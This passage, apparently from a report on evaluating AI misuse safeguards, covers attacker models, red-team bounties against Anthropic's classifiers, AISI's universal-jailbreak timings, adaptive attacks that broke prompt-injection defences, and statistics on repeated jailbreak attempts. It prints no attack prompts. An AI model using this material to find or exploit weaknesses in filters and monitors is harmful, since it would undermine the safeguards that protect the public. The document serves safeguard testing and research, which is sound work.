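The manual gives the example of a terminal protected by a code number. Users choose codes of four to six different digits, and the system rejects simple sequences. In the worst case everyone picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible codes. The rules for locking the terminal allow 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, which earns one point for time. A layman could do it with standard equipment and public knowledge, which adds no points, and the manual's total is 1. The manual describes the access as "easy",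 which ought to add another point, but "unlimited" seems more accurate because nobody supervises these terminals. The terminal fails at all five levels with either 1 point or 2.

The same table can show what each part of the attacker model contributes to a verdict on an AI filter. If an expert needs six weeks to find a universal jailbreak, using public knowledge, standard equipment and an unmonitored account, the score is 7 for time and 6 for expertise, 13 in all.

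| Change to the example | Points | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 |
| The work takes three months | 16 | 3 |
| The attacker needs sensitive design information | 20 | 4 |
| A monitor may catch the attacker during the six weeks | 23 | 4 |
| Both of the last two | 30 | 5 |
| Someone publishes the method, and a layman can use it within a day | 0 | None |

The monitor scores 10 points because the scale rates access as difficult when an attacker needs it for a month or more and risks detection. If an attacker could do most of the work on a private copy, they would need less access, and the monitor would score fewer points.

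This is only an illustration, since the table was not designed for AI filters. <br>

According to CCUF (2026), the forum for Common Criteria users, the standards bodies have a project on applying attack potential to deep learning. According to the manual, even its values for ordinary products are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for the technology. Laboratories score smartcards with a different table, which rates finding an attack separately from carrying it out, as shown in slides by the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026). Separate scores suit filters well, because a universal jailbreak may take an expert weeks to find but anyone else only a minute to repeat.

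The points above are still in use. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in the annex on attack potential but does not change the points. Combitech, a certification body, cites the 2022 manual in certificates numbered 2026. In May, ISO/IEC issued a revised edition of their own version, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), so comparing scores requires knowing which edition the laboratory used.

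The table assigns no points for motivation. The manual explains that the word can refer to the likelihood of an attack, the value of the target or the resources an attacker will commit, and that motivation indicates much about likelihood only in extreme cases. The table scores the resources directly, which avoids Herley's complaint about the "sufficiently motivated attacker".

A certificate also doesn't cover attackers stronger than those named in it. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, explains in a note to laboratories that a level 2 evaluation does not consider attacks needing 14 points or more. The absence of such attacks from a level 2 report is therefore not evidence that they don't exist.

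### Does secrecy count?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. The reasons for Kerckhoffs's principle are practical. Employees leave, adversaries obtain devices, and outsiders work out designs from how products behave. An owner can replace a lost key in minutes, but replacing a design can take years.

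The usual objection is that secrecy still slows attackers, who must first reconstruct the design, and that the owner can use the delay to detect the attack or repair the flaw. The Common Criteria partly reflect this in how they score the difficulty of an attack. They add 11 points if the attack depends on the most closely guarded design information, slightly more than the 10 they add for three months of work.

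A leak can remove this credit at once, and the owner may never find out. If the filter in the example depended on a critical secret, it would score 24 and pass level 4. After a leak, the same filter would score 13 and pass only level 2. A sensible tester would report both scores, so that the owner can rely on the lower one and treat the difference as a bonus while the secret lasts.

AI filters complicate Kerckhoffs's principle because their learned parameters are partly like a design and partly like a key. The developer can keep them secret but has to train a new filter to replace them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates three kinds of access. An attacker may have the complete model with its parameters, may query it and see its numerical scores, or may see only its final answers. Giving testers the design documents follows from Kerckhoffs's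 principle. Giving them the parameters as well makes sense if the adversary model should include theft of the parameters.

### Safes and nuclear plants

UL, a US product-testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under its standard UL 687, and each rating specifies a set of tools and a number of minutes. A TL-15 safe has resisted testers with specified hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe has resisted a somewhat larger set for 30. The letters TR add cutting torches and TX adds explosives, so a TXTL-60 safe has resisted tools, torches and explosives for an hour. Only time spent working on the safe counts, not pauses or changes of tool, so a real burglary with the same tools would probably take longer.

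A UL rating gives the buyer a number of minutes to compare with the time it takes for an alarm to go off and the police to arrive. It does not guarantee that nobody can open the safe. If the alarm and police response take 20 minutes, a TL-30 safe is adequate against burglars with the named tools, and a TL-15 safe may not be. The rating's scope matters as much as the minutes, since the basic TL-15 and TL-30 ratings cover only the door and front face.

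People can reasonably rely on a safe's rating, even though one failed attempt on one safe should prove very little by the arithmetic for null results, because steel of a given thickness resists a given tool for about the same time each time, and safes from the same production line are nearly identical. Filters lack this regularity. A new idea can cut the time needed to defeat a filter from weeks to seconds, so a filter rated at "100 hours" would deserve less trust than a safe rated at 30 minutes.

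At nuclear plants, the attackers' numbers and tactics matter more than their tools. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that each plant's security force must be able to defeat. The public version of the rule, revised in 2007, describes well-trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or die, may split into several groups, know which equipment to target and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. A trained team plays these attackers in mock assaults against the plant's guards. A 2005 law required the regulator to stage such exercises at each plant at least once every three years.

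The regulator keeps the exact number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret, because a real group that knew them could bring more people. As a result, the public cannot judge what a successful defence proves. The model also has a deliberate upper limit. A separate rule excuses plant operators from defending against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. A plant can therefore pass every exercise without being tested against a foreign army.

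Choosing the limit is partly a political decision. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the regulator had revised the threat after the attacks of September 2001. It found that the process made some changes appear to be based on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against, rather than on an assessment of terrorists' abilities. Any organisation that pays for its own safeguards has the same incentive to assume an attacker that is cheap to defend against.

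### Static and adaptive attackers

All three schemes let the attackers respond to what they find, but many tests of AI safeguards use a static attacker. This is a fixed set of attacks chosen without reference to the safeguard under test, often because they had worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguard and changes the attack in response.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models, using methods tuned to each one. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero. Two of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Their attack success rates were as low as 1% in a static test, but above 95% for both in an adaptive one. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people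 found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other, though these counts do not give a success rate.

The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring program. They also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because each was tested under its own conditions. Each defence was also tested alone, whereas a company might combine several. The researchers deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to establish whether the defences could be broken, so the study leaves open how little computing power an attack would need. It shows that the near-zero figures do not hold for a determined attacker, but a casual one might succeed much less often.

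A static test is a fair model of the many real attackers who copy a published method and give up if it fails. It is also easy to repeat after every change to a safeguard. But it is a mistake to present its result as the safeguard's strength against all attackers.

For monitors, the tester also has to choose an attack policy, which is the rule the simulated attacker uses to decide how to act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in November 2026 that this choice can make evaluations misleading.

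### The strongest attacker or a realistic one

Nasr and colleagues argue for assuming the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A good result against a weaker attacker may reflect that attacker's limits rather than the safeguard's quality. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Similarly, cryptographers' definitions of security typically cover every possible attacker within a stated limit on computation, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet.

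Cryptographers can use such a demanding standard because they can easily make a key harder to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. No one knows how to strengthen filters as easily, and perhaps no filter can withstand the strongest attacker. A company that has to choose a filter will probably ignore a test that every filter fails, because the test can't help it choose.

The alternative is to model the attackers a safeguard is likely to meet. Financial regulators do this with threat-led tests, in which testers imitate groups known to target banks. Testing against a realistic model can distinguish a filter that stops most of the likely attackers from one that stops hardly any, and the owner can use the results to decide where more money would help. But the model depends on a guess about what attackers can do. If the guess is too low, the safeguard passes the test and then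 fails in use. Past attacks are an uncertain guide, because undetected ones are missing from the record and new tools can give a novice the abilities of an expert.

The choice of attacker should depend mainly on whether the owner can recover from being wrong. Testers should assume the strongest attacker when a single success could do most of the damage and nobody can repair the safeguard afterwards. This applies to publishing a model's parameters, because the developer cannot recall the copies and attackers can work on them unobserved for years. Smartcards are a milder case. GlobalPlatform points out that their makers often cannot update them, while connected devices regularly receive patches. Researchers who claim that a new defence is robust should also test it against the strongest attacker, because their claim does not limit who might attack.

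Testers can assume a realistic attacker when the test informs a decision that the owner can revise, such as choosing between two filters, setting a security budget, or opening a monitored service to a limited group of customers. If the assumption about the attacker is wrong, the owner can tighten the filter or close the service. This works only if somebody notices the failure in time, so a company that relies on this assumption also needs a tested monitor.

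Testers can reduce the risk from misjudging the attacker's strength by also reporting attacks that only a slightly stronger attacker could carry out. Common Criteria evaluators must report any such attacks they find at each level. For example, two products may both pass level 3 even though the easiest known attack is rated at 14 points for the first and 19 for the second. An attacker just one point stronger than the level assumes could defeat the first product, so its owner has more reason to worry about having guessed wrong.

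## Red-team testing of AI filters and monitors

A red team attacks the real safeguard as the attacker described in an adversary model would. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) includes red-team testing in a five-step process for misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The attack takes place in the third step.

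| Step | What the developer produces |
|---|---|
| State the requirement | A claim about what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the threat actors and assumptions |
| Plan the safeguards | A list of the safeguards and a description of each |
| Gather evidence | Results of red-team tests, fixed sets of attacks and automated attacks, with outsiders collecting or checking some of them |
| Plan regular reassessment | A plan for testing again as new jailbreaks appear |
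| Decide whether this is enough | A written argument that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to, which outsiders can criticise |

The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". This requirement is broad and still needs an adversary model.

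For the second step, the Institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards, such as filters, stop someone who has access to the model from getting harmful answers. Access safeguards, such as account bans, deny that person access. Maintenance safeguards, such as a routine for fixing newly reported jailbreaks, keep the other two kinds effective. A red team that attacks only the filter leaves the access and maintenance safeguards untested. The Institute's process does not cover theft of the model, which needs a separate test.

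The fifth step is the hardest to standardise. AISI published an example to help with it in May 2025. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* builds a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, around the results of safeguard tests.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are an example of the third step. The company mainly wanted to stop people without scientific training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The filter therefore had to withstand universal jailbreaks.

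For the first trial, 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times. Participants could query the filtered model and had a description of its architecture.

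The 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper scored participants' answers against those of a version of the model without safeguards. That version answered each of the ten forbidden questions, and a language model turned its answers into a marking scheme of key points. A participant's answer passed if it earned at least half the average mark of the unguarded answers. For most of the trial, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more, although few real attackers would get such feedback.

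Anthropic estimated the effort by counting the blocks of time in which each person was active, then adjusting the total to match the hours participants reported. The estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of 3,000 hours is therefore cautious.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None had passing answers to all ten questions, but nine had them for more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports.

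The choice of questions strongly affected the results, with only four reports succeeding on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. With ten questions like the easiest, the same participants might have found several universal jailbreaks against the same filter. The paper recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Most of the best reports scored well by exploiting the marking scheme, with answers that contained too little useful detail to deserve their marks. The nine best reports were therefore probably less dangerous than they looked, which is partly reassuring. But this also weakens the null result, because participants spent time fooling the marker that they could have spent attacking the filter.

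A further check suggests that many attempts never really tested the filter. Anthropic replayed a tenth of the participants' queries against different versions of the system. Only about 16% succeeded even on a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filter. The success rate was 14% on a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with an added filter on inputs, and 0.5% with a second filter on outputs. The two filters therefore removed about 96% of the successes that remained after safety training, which measures their contribution better than the total number of attempts does.

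One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens, or fragments of text, reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer, and did not count the report. That is fair for a claim about the classifier, but for a claim about the whole service the report should count as a failure, because an attacker can use the text whichever component let it through.

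### Partial jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's later tests partly addressed this objection by also counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got passing answers to more than five of eight questions. Under a similar rule, the first trial would have recorded nine failures instead of none.

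Anthropic defends the stricter goal on the grounds that making a weapon takes many steps. In its paper's simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was the most successful participant's rate. The chance of getting detailed answers to every step would be 0.6% for a ten-step process and about 0.004% for a twenty-step one. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. If an attacker can fill the gaps from a textbook or a knowledgeable friend, six answers out of ten could be most of what they need.

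Partial jailbreaks can have serious consequences in other subjects. In 2026, the US government reportedly cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and "non-universal" (Willison, 2026). A test that counted only universal jailbreaks would not have counted it as a failure.

### The public demonstration

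The public test of February 2025 had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Its participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model and spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 11 hours each on average.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had not met its definition. If Anthropic had ended the test after five days, it would have reported that nobody had succeeded.

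According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the results, the company offered $10,000 on the third day to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid a total of $55,000 to the four who succeeded. They succeeded after the offer, but by then participants had also had more time to learn how the filter behaved, so the test cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the extra time.

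The scoring program also made mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Marking everything again with a better procedure would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. Errors this rare hardly affect an average over thousands of submissions, but a single one can decide whether a participant is credited with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic re-marked the submissions of the two participants who had finished one question short.

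Anthropic notes that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The marking program told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could also keep trying for more than a week.

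### Costs, repairs and retests

The prototype that survived the first bounty refused too much ordinary traffic for Anthropic to release it. The improved filter refused far less but covered only chemical weapons. A version covering the prototype's wider range of subjects refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This broader version did better than the prototype on replayed attacks, but participants had not designed those attacks to defeat it. The improved filter also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

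The 2026 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reports Anthropic's tests after it repaired the weaknesses, comparing four designs. The previous generation checks questions and answers separately, and its successor checks them together. The two-stage design screens everything with a filter that needs little compute and sends suspicious conversations to a better one. The production version uses a probe as its first stage, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute.

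| Design | Attempts | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the production version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run one of its larger models. The refusal rate comes from a month when the filter ran alongside the live service.

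The gain in strength is less certain. The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk finds, about one in 198,000 attempts compared with one in 53,000 for the previous generation. But if it were as weak as the previous generation, testers would average 3.7 such finds in 198,000 attempts and would make one or none about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent.

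The conditions also changed between rounds. The filters protected different models. Before testing the two-stage design, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants the old questions and their marking schemes for practice. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the later designs may be better than the comparison suggests, although the new questions could have made the task harder.

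The two-stage design provides the best evidence of how much a null result depends on the testers. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside it found some with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters, where thousands of hours of human testing had found very little.

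### Minutes, hours and every system broken

AISI has tested the safeguards of several leading developers and, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined. Because every system could be broken, AISI also compares how long its experts took to find each jailbreak to judge which safeguards are stronger.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
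|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different developers, same subject | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes, outside biology | 5 hours, biology |
| Public or private parameters | 20 minutes, public | 5 hours, private |

The widely repeated figure that safeguards became 40 times harder to break in six months comes from the first comparison. The testers broke the older model with a method that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer model. The ten minutes recorded for the older model therefore excludes the time someone else had spent discovering that method. The figure is fair for an attacker who can look up published methods, but it exaggerates the change for one who has to start from nothing.

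Each of these times also comes from very few attacks by specialists, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Xander Davies, who leads the work, called time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. AISI's data support this, since a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models in a public competition.

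A developer that has put most of its effort into biology can truthfully report a strong result there, even if an attacker could still get past its safeguards on other subjects in ten minutes. The requirement in the first step therefore has to name the subject, and readers should not assume the result holds for any other.

In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's own report, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

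A retest therefore needs to search for new attacks as well as replay old ones, because replaying them can confirm only that the repairs work. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-5.6 tests that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the weakness and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of one processor running for 80 years, and planned to continue after release.

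OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those tests, but the refusal rate does not measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

The largest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. It records 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts in a competition from 16 to 27 November 2026. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 231 independent attempts. A success means a single break, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

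### When a red team finds nothing

Gray Swan's figures also show how much results depend on who the testers are. Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26%, broke any model. If a developer had picked five participants at random, there would have been a 22% chance that none of them had broken one. A small team can therefore find no weaknesses because of who happened to be on it. Planting a known weakness beforehand would show whether the team can find one.

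Adding testers helps less if they have all read the same papers and follow the same forums, because they will try similar attacks. Anthropic's 183 participants may therefore amount to far fewer independent searches, and Anthropic acknowledges that they represented only a subset of possible attackers. Developers can look for testers with different backgrounds, and can also combine human testers with automated search, as OpenAI did.

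Bounty payments affect who takes part and what they try. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, about $20 per estimated hour of work, and most participants could not count on earning anything. For a tester with a 5% chance of success in 100 hours, a $15,000 prize is worth $750 on average, or $7.50 an hour. Many experts could earn more elsewhere, and a criminal buyer might pay more for a working jailbreak.

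The payment rules matter as well as the amount. In the first trial, participants received the full payment for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to seek more. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail. It also moved money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. This makes sense if universal jailbreaks are the main danger, but it gives testers less reason to report the narrower weaknesses that concerned Willison.

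A safeguard is more likely to survive a test with a short deadline. One universal jailbreak in Anthropic's later tests took 100 hours to find, roughly four times what the average active participant had spent in the first bounty. Few people with jobs could spend 100 hours on a one-week test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that bounties should run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two on a narrow topic.

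Leaving account bans on during a test may end a search that a real attacker would continue from a new account, but switching them off makes the whole service look weaker than it is. OpenAI disabled some enforcement so that AISI's testers could examine individual parts of the system, and let them read its monitor models' reasoning to find weaknesses faster. A test of a monitor, however, should keep the bans, because the response to an alarm is part of what needs testing. It should also record how many accounts the attacker used up.

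Outsiders may also never hear about the failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. The public therefore cannot easily distinguish a bounty that found nothing from one whose findings remain secret. The agreements also deter some capable testers, which makes a bounty more likely to find nothing, regardless of how strong the filter is.

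Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a jailbreak published before the developer has repaired the weakness. They propose that testers be free to describe their work in general terms once a repair is in place or a set period has passed, and to warn governments and other affected developers. Anthropic has already gone some way towards this with an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It requires no agreement, and researchers may publish after settling the timing with the company.

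Google rejects the idea of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method. Even if fixes do take long-term work, Google still needs to know which jailbreaks to fix.

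The developer often pays the testers and also judges their results. A company that wants to advertise a strong safeguard has an incentive to rate a jailbreak as minor, and a contractor who wants more work has an incentive not to argue. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, says the developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious the problems are. This is one side's account and doesn't show that any particular result is wrong, but it is a reason to ask who set the criteria for judging results and whether the testers could publish a disagreement.

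Government testers avoid the problem of payment but still need the developer's cooperation. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably end it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation, funded partly by the developers, that would receive reports, score them by a common standard and publish how long each repair took. Until such an organisation exists, they want developers to publish their scoring criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

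## Measuring strength by the attacker's effort

A test result of only "broken" or "not broken" leaves out most of what the testers learned. AISI's jailbreak timings and the minutes in a safe's rating also record how much work the attackers had to do. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed using that work as the basic unit for measuring security.

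Engineers usually measure reliability in failures per hour of use, which means little for a system that nobody has attacked. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure the attacker's effort instead, which combines time, money, skill and experience. Effort includes work done away from the target, such as studying a similar system. It also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as bribery, where a larger bribe changes the chance of success but takes no longer to offer.

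The standard measure at the time was the US Defense Department's Orange Book, which ranked systems by how they were designed and built. A higher-ranked system might be harder to break into, but nobody knew how much harder, or whether it was harder at all.

### Effort to breach

Let $E$ be the effort an attacker needs for the next breach. The security function is the chance that the system survives an effort of $e$:

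$$R(e) = P(E > e).$$

The simplest assumption is that every hour of attack has the same chance of success, however many hours have already failed. Then $R(e) = \exp(-\lambda e)$, where $\lambda$ is the breach rate, and the average effort needed for a breach is $1/\lambda$. For an attacker with a 5% chance of success in 100 hours, that average is about 1,950 hours.

Littlewood and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the rate stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the rate should fall as those run out, but they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. Only experiments could show whether the two effects cancel out. $R(e)$ may also level off above zero, which would mean that some systems survive unlimited effort.

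If the success rate $\lambda$ is constant and attacker $i$ spends effort $e_i$, the chance that the system survives all the attackers is $e^{-\lambda \sum e_i}$, which depends only on their total effort. A thousand people who each spend an hour are then as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. That seems wrong for a search that takes weeks of accumulated insight, and it is a reason to distrust the total hours quoted for a bounty unless the organisers also say how those hours were divided among the attackers.

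Attackers can also share what they learn from failed attempts. Someone who has tried 90% of the possible passwords without success can sell the list of failed guesses, because a buyer would have only the remaining 10% to try. A measurement of effort therefore applies only to attackers who start with a particular level of knowledge.

### Experiments with student attackers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment to find out whether researchers could measure an attacker's effort. The target was 22 Unix workstations in everyday use at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers planned to have 10 to 15 final-year computer engineering students, all with ordinary accounts, attack the workstations while an experimenter recorded what they did. They planted no flaws because they wanted realistic data.

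They had no good way to combine skill and hours into one measure, so they chose students of similar ability. Most later measurements of effort have the same problem. Some count an expert's hour the same as a novice's. Others use only expert testers, so we learn little about how much effort anyone else would need.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on later experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase they rarely succeed, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any early breach to luck. In the standard attack phase they succeed much more often. In the innovative phase success becomes rare again, presumably because they have used up the known methods and must invent new ones. Times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential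 distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate.

So the simple model seems to work for the middle of an attack, at least for students attacking a university network in the 1990s, but it would mislead a tester who applied it to the whole attack. A test that stops during the learning phase makes the system look too strong. The five days without a success at the start of Anthropic's public demonstration may have been such a phase, although the prizes also changed during that week. A rate taken from the standard phase exaggerates what the same people could do once they had run out of known methods.

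### Many attempts at the same request

With language models, the easiest kind of effort to count is the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

This holds for a single request. Testers normally have hundreds of requests and report one average success rate. If some requests are harder than others, using that average as $p$ in the formula overstates the attacker's success from the second attempt onwards. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but the share of successful requests can't rise above 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

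Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never succeed. The expected share of requests with at least one success in $N$ attempts is

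$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 49.5$, the average success rate is again 1%, but about a quarter of the requests succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

| Attempts per request | All requests alike, at 1% | Beta(0.5, 49.5), average 1% |
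|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 78% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 93% |

The two columns are nearly the same at ten attempts, so a small test can't distinguish them. After a thousand attempts, the attacker has still failed on 22% of the requests in one column and almost none in the other. For large $N$, the share of requests on which the attacker still fails shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving that share takes four times as many attempts, whereas it would take only 69 more if all requests were alike.

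A filter that blocks 99% of single attempts is only mildly reassuring for the developer, because an attacker who can script repeated attempts can still get answers to more than three quarters of the requests.

### Predicting a large attack from a small test

A thousand attempts on each of several hundred requests is expensive. Feng and colleagues offer a cheaper method, called SABER. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request, perhaps 100, and counts the successes. A standard fitting procedure then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. If $S_n$ is the share of requests that succeeded within $n$ attempts, the prediction for $N$ attempts is

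$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the example above, $S_{100}$ is 43% and the formula predicts 82% at a thousand attempts, a little higher than the true 78%. The prediction is too high because $\beta$ is unusually large. SABER's correction for such cases adds $\beta + (\alpha-1)/2$ to both $n$ and $N$, which brings the prediction to 78%.

In tests on real models, SABER used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A naive baseline was off by 12.04 points, so SABER's error was more than 85% smaller by either figure. In simulations with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ almost as good as 1,000 did.

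In the experiments against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can therefore misidentify the more dangerous one.

Extrapolation from a small budget can go wrong in several ways. A hundred attempts reveal very little about requests that succeed once in ten thousand, so the estimate for those requests depends on the fitted curve. The Beta model also assumes that every request succeeds eventually. If some requests are impossible, as Littlewood and colleagues thought some systems might be, the prediction will be too high.

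The estimated success rate will be too low if the real attacker uses a better method than the tester did. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a stronger attack can change the form of the curve as well as its height. With a weak attack, a few requests almost never succeed, so the share that resists every attempt falls slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. A strong enough attack gives every request some minimum chance of success, so the share falls exponentially. If that minimum were 0.5% per attempt, fewer than 1% of requests would resist a thousand attempts, compared with 22% in the example. The change appeared in a small Llama model but not in a stronger OpenAI model under attack. A developer can't assume in advance which one its own model will resemble.

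Scoring errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. SABER treats the attacker, the model and the judge as one process, so it counts any answer the judge accepts as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless answer in a thousand, about 63% of requests will have at least one false success after a thousand attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. People therefore need to check the successes at large $N$ by hand.

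Finally, the predictions assume that an attacker repeats the same procedure against a filter that doesn't change. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers describe one set of requests under one procedure and may change if either does.

### Attempts that cost different amounts

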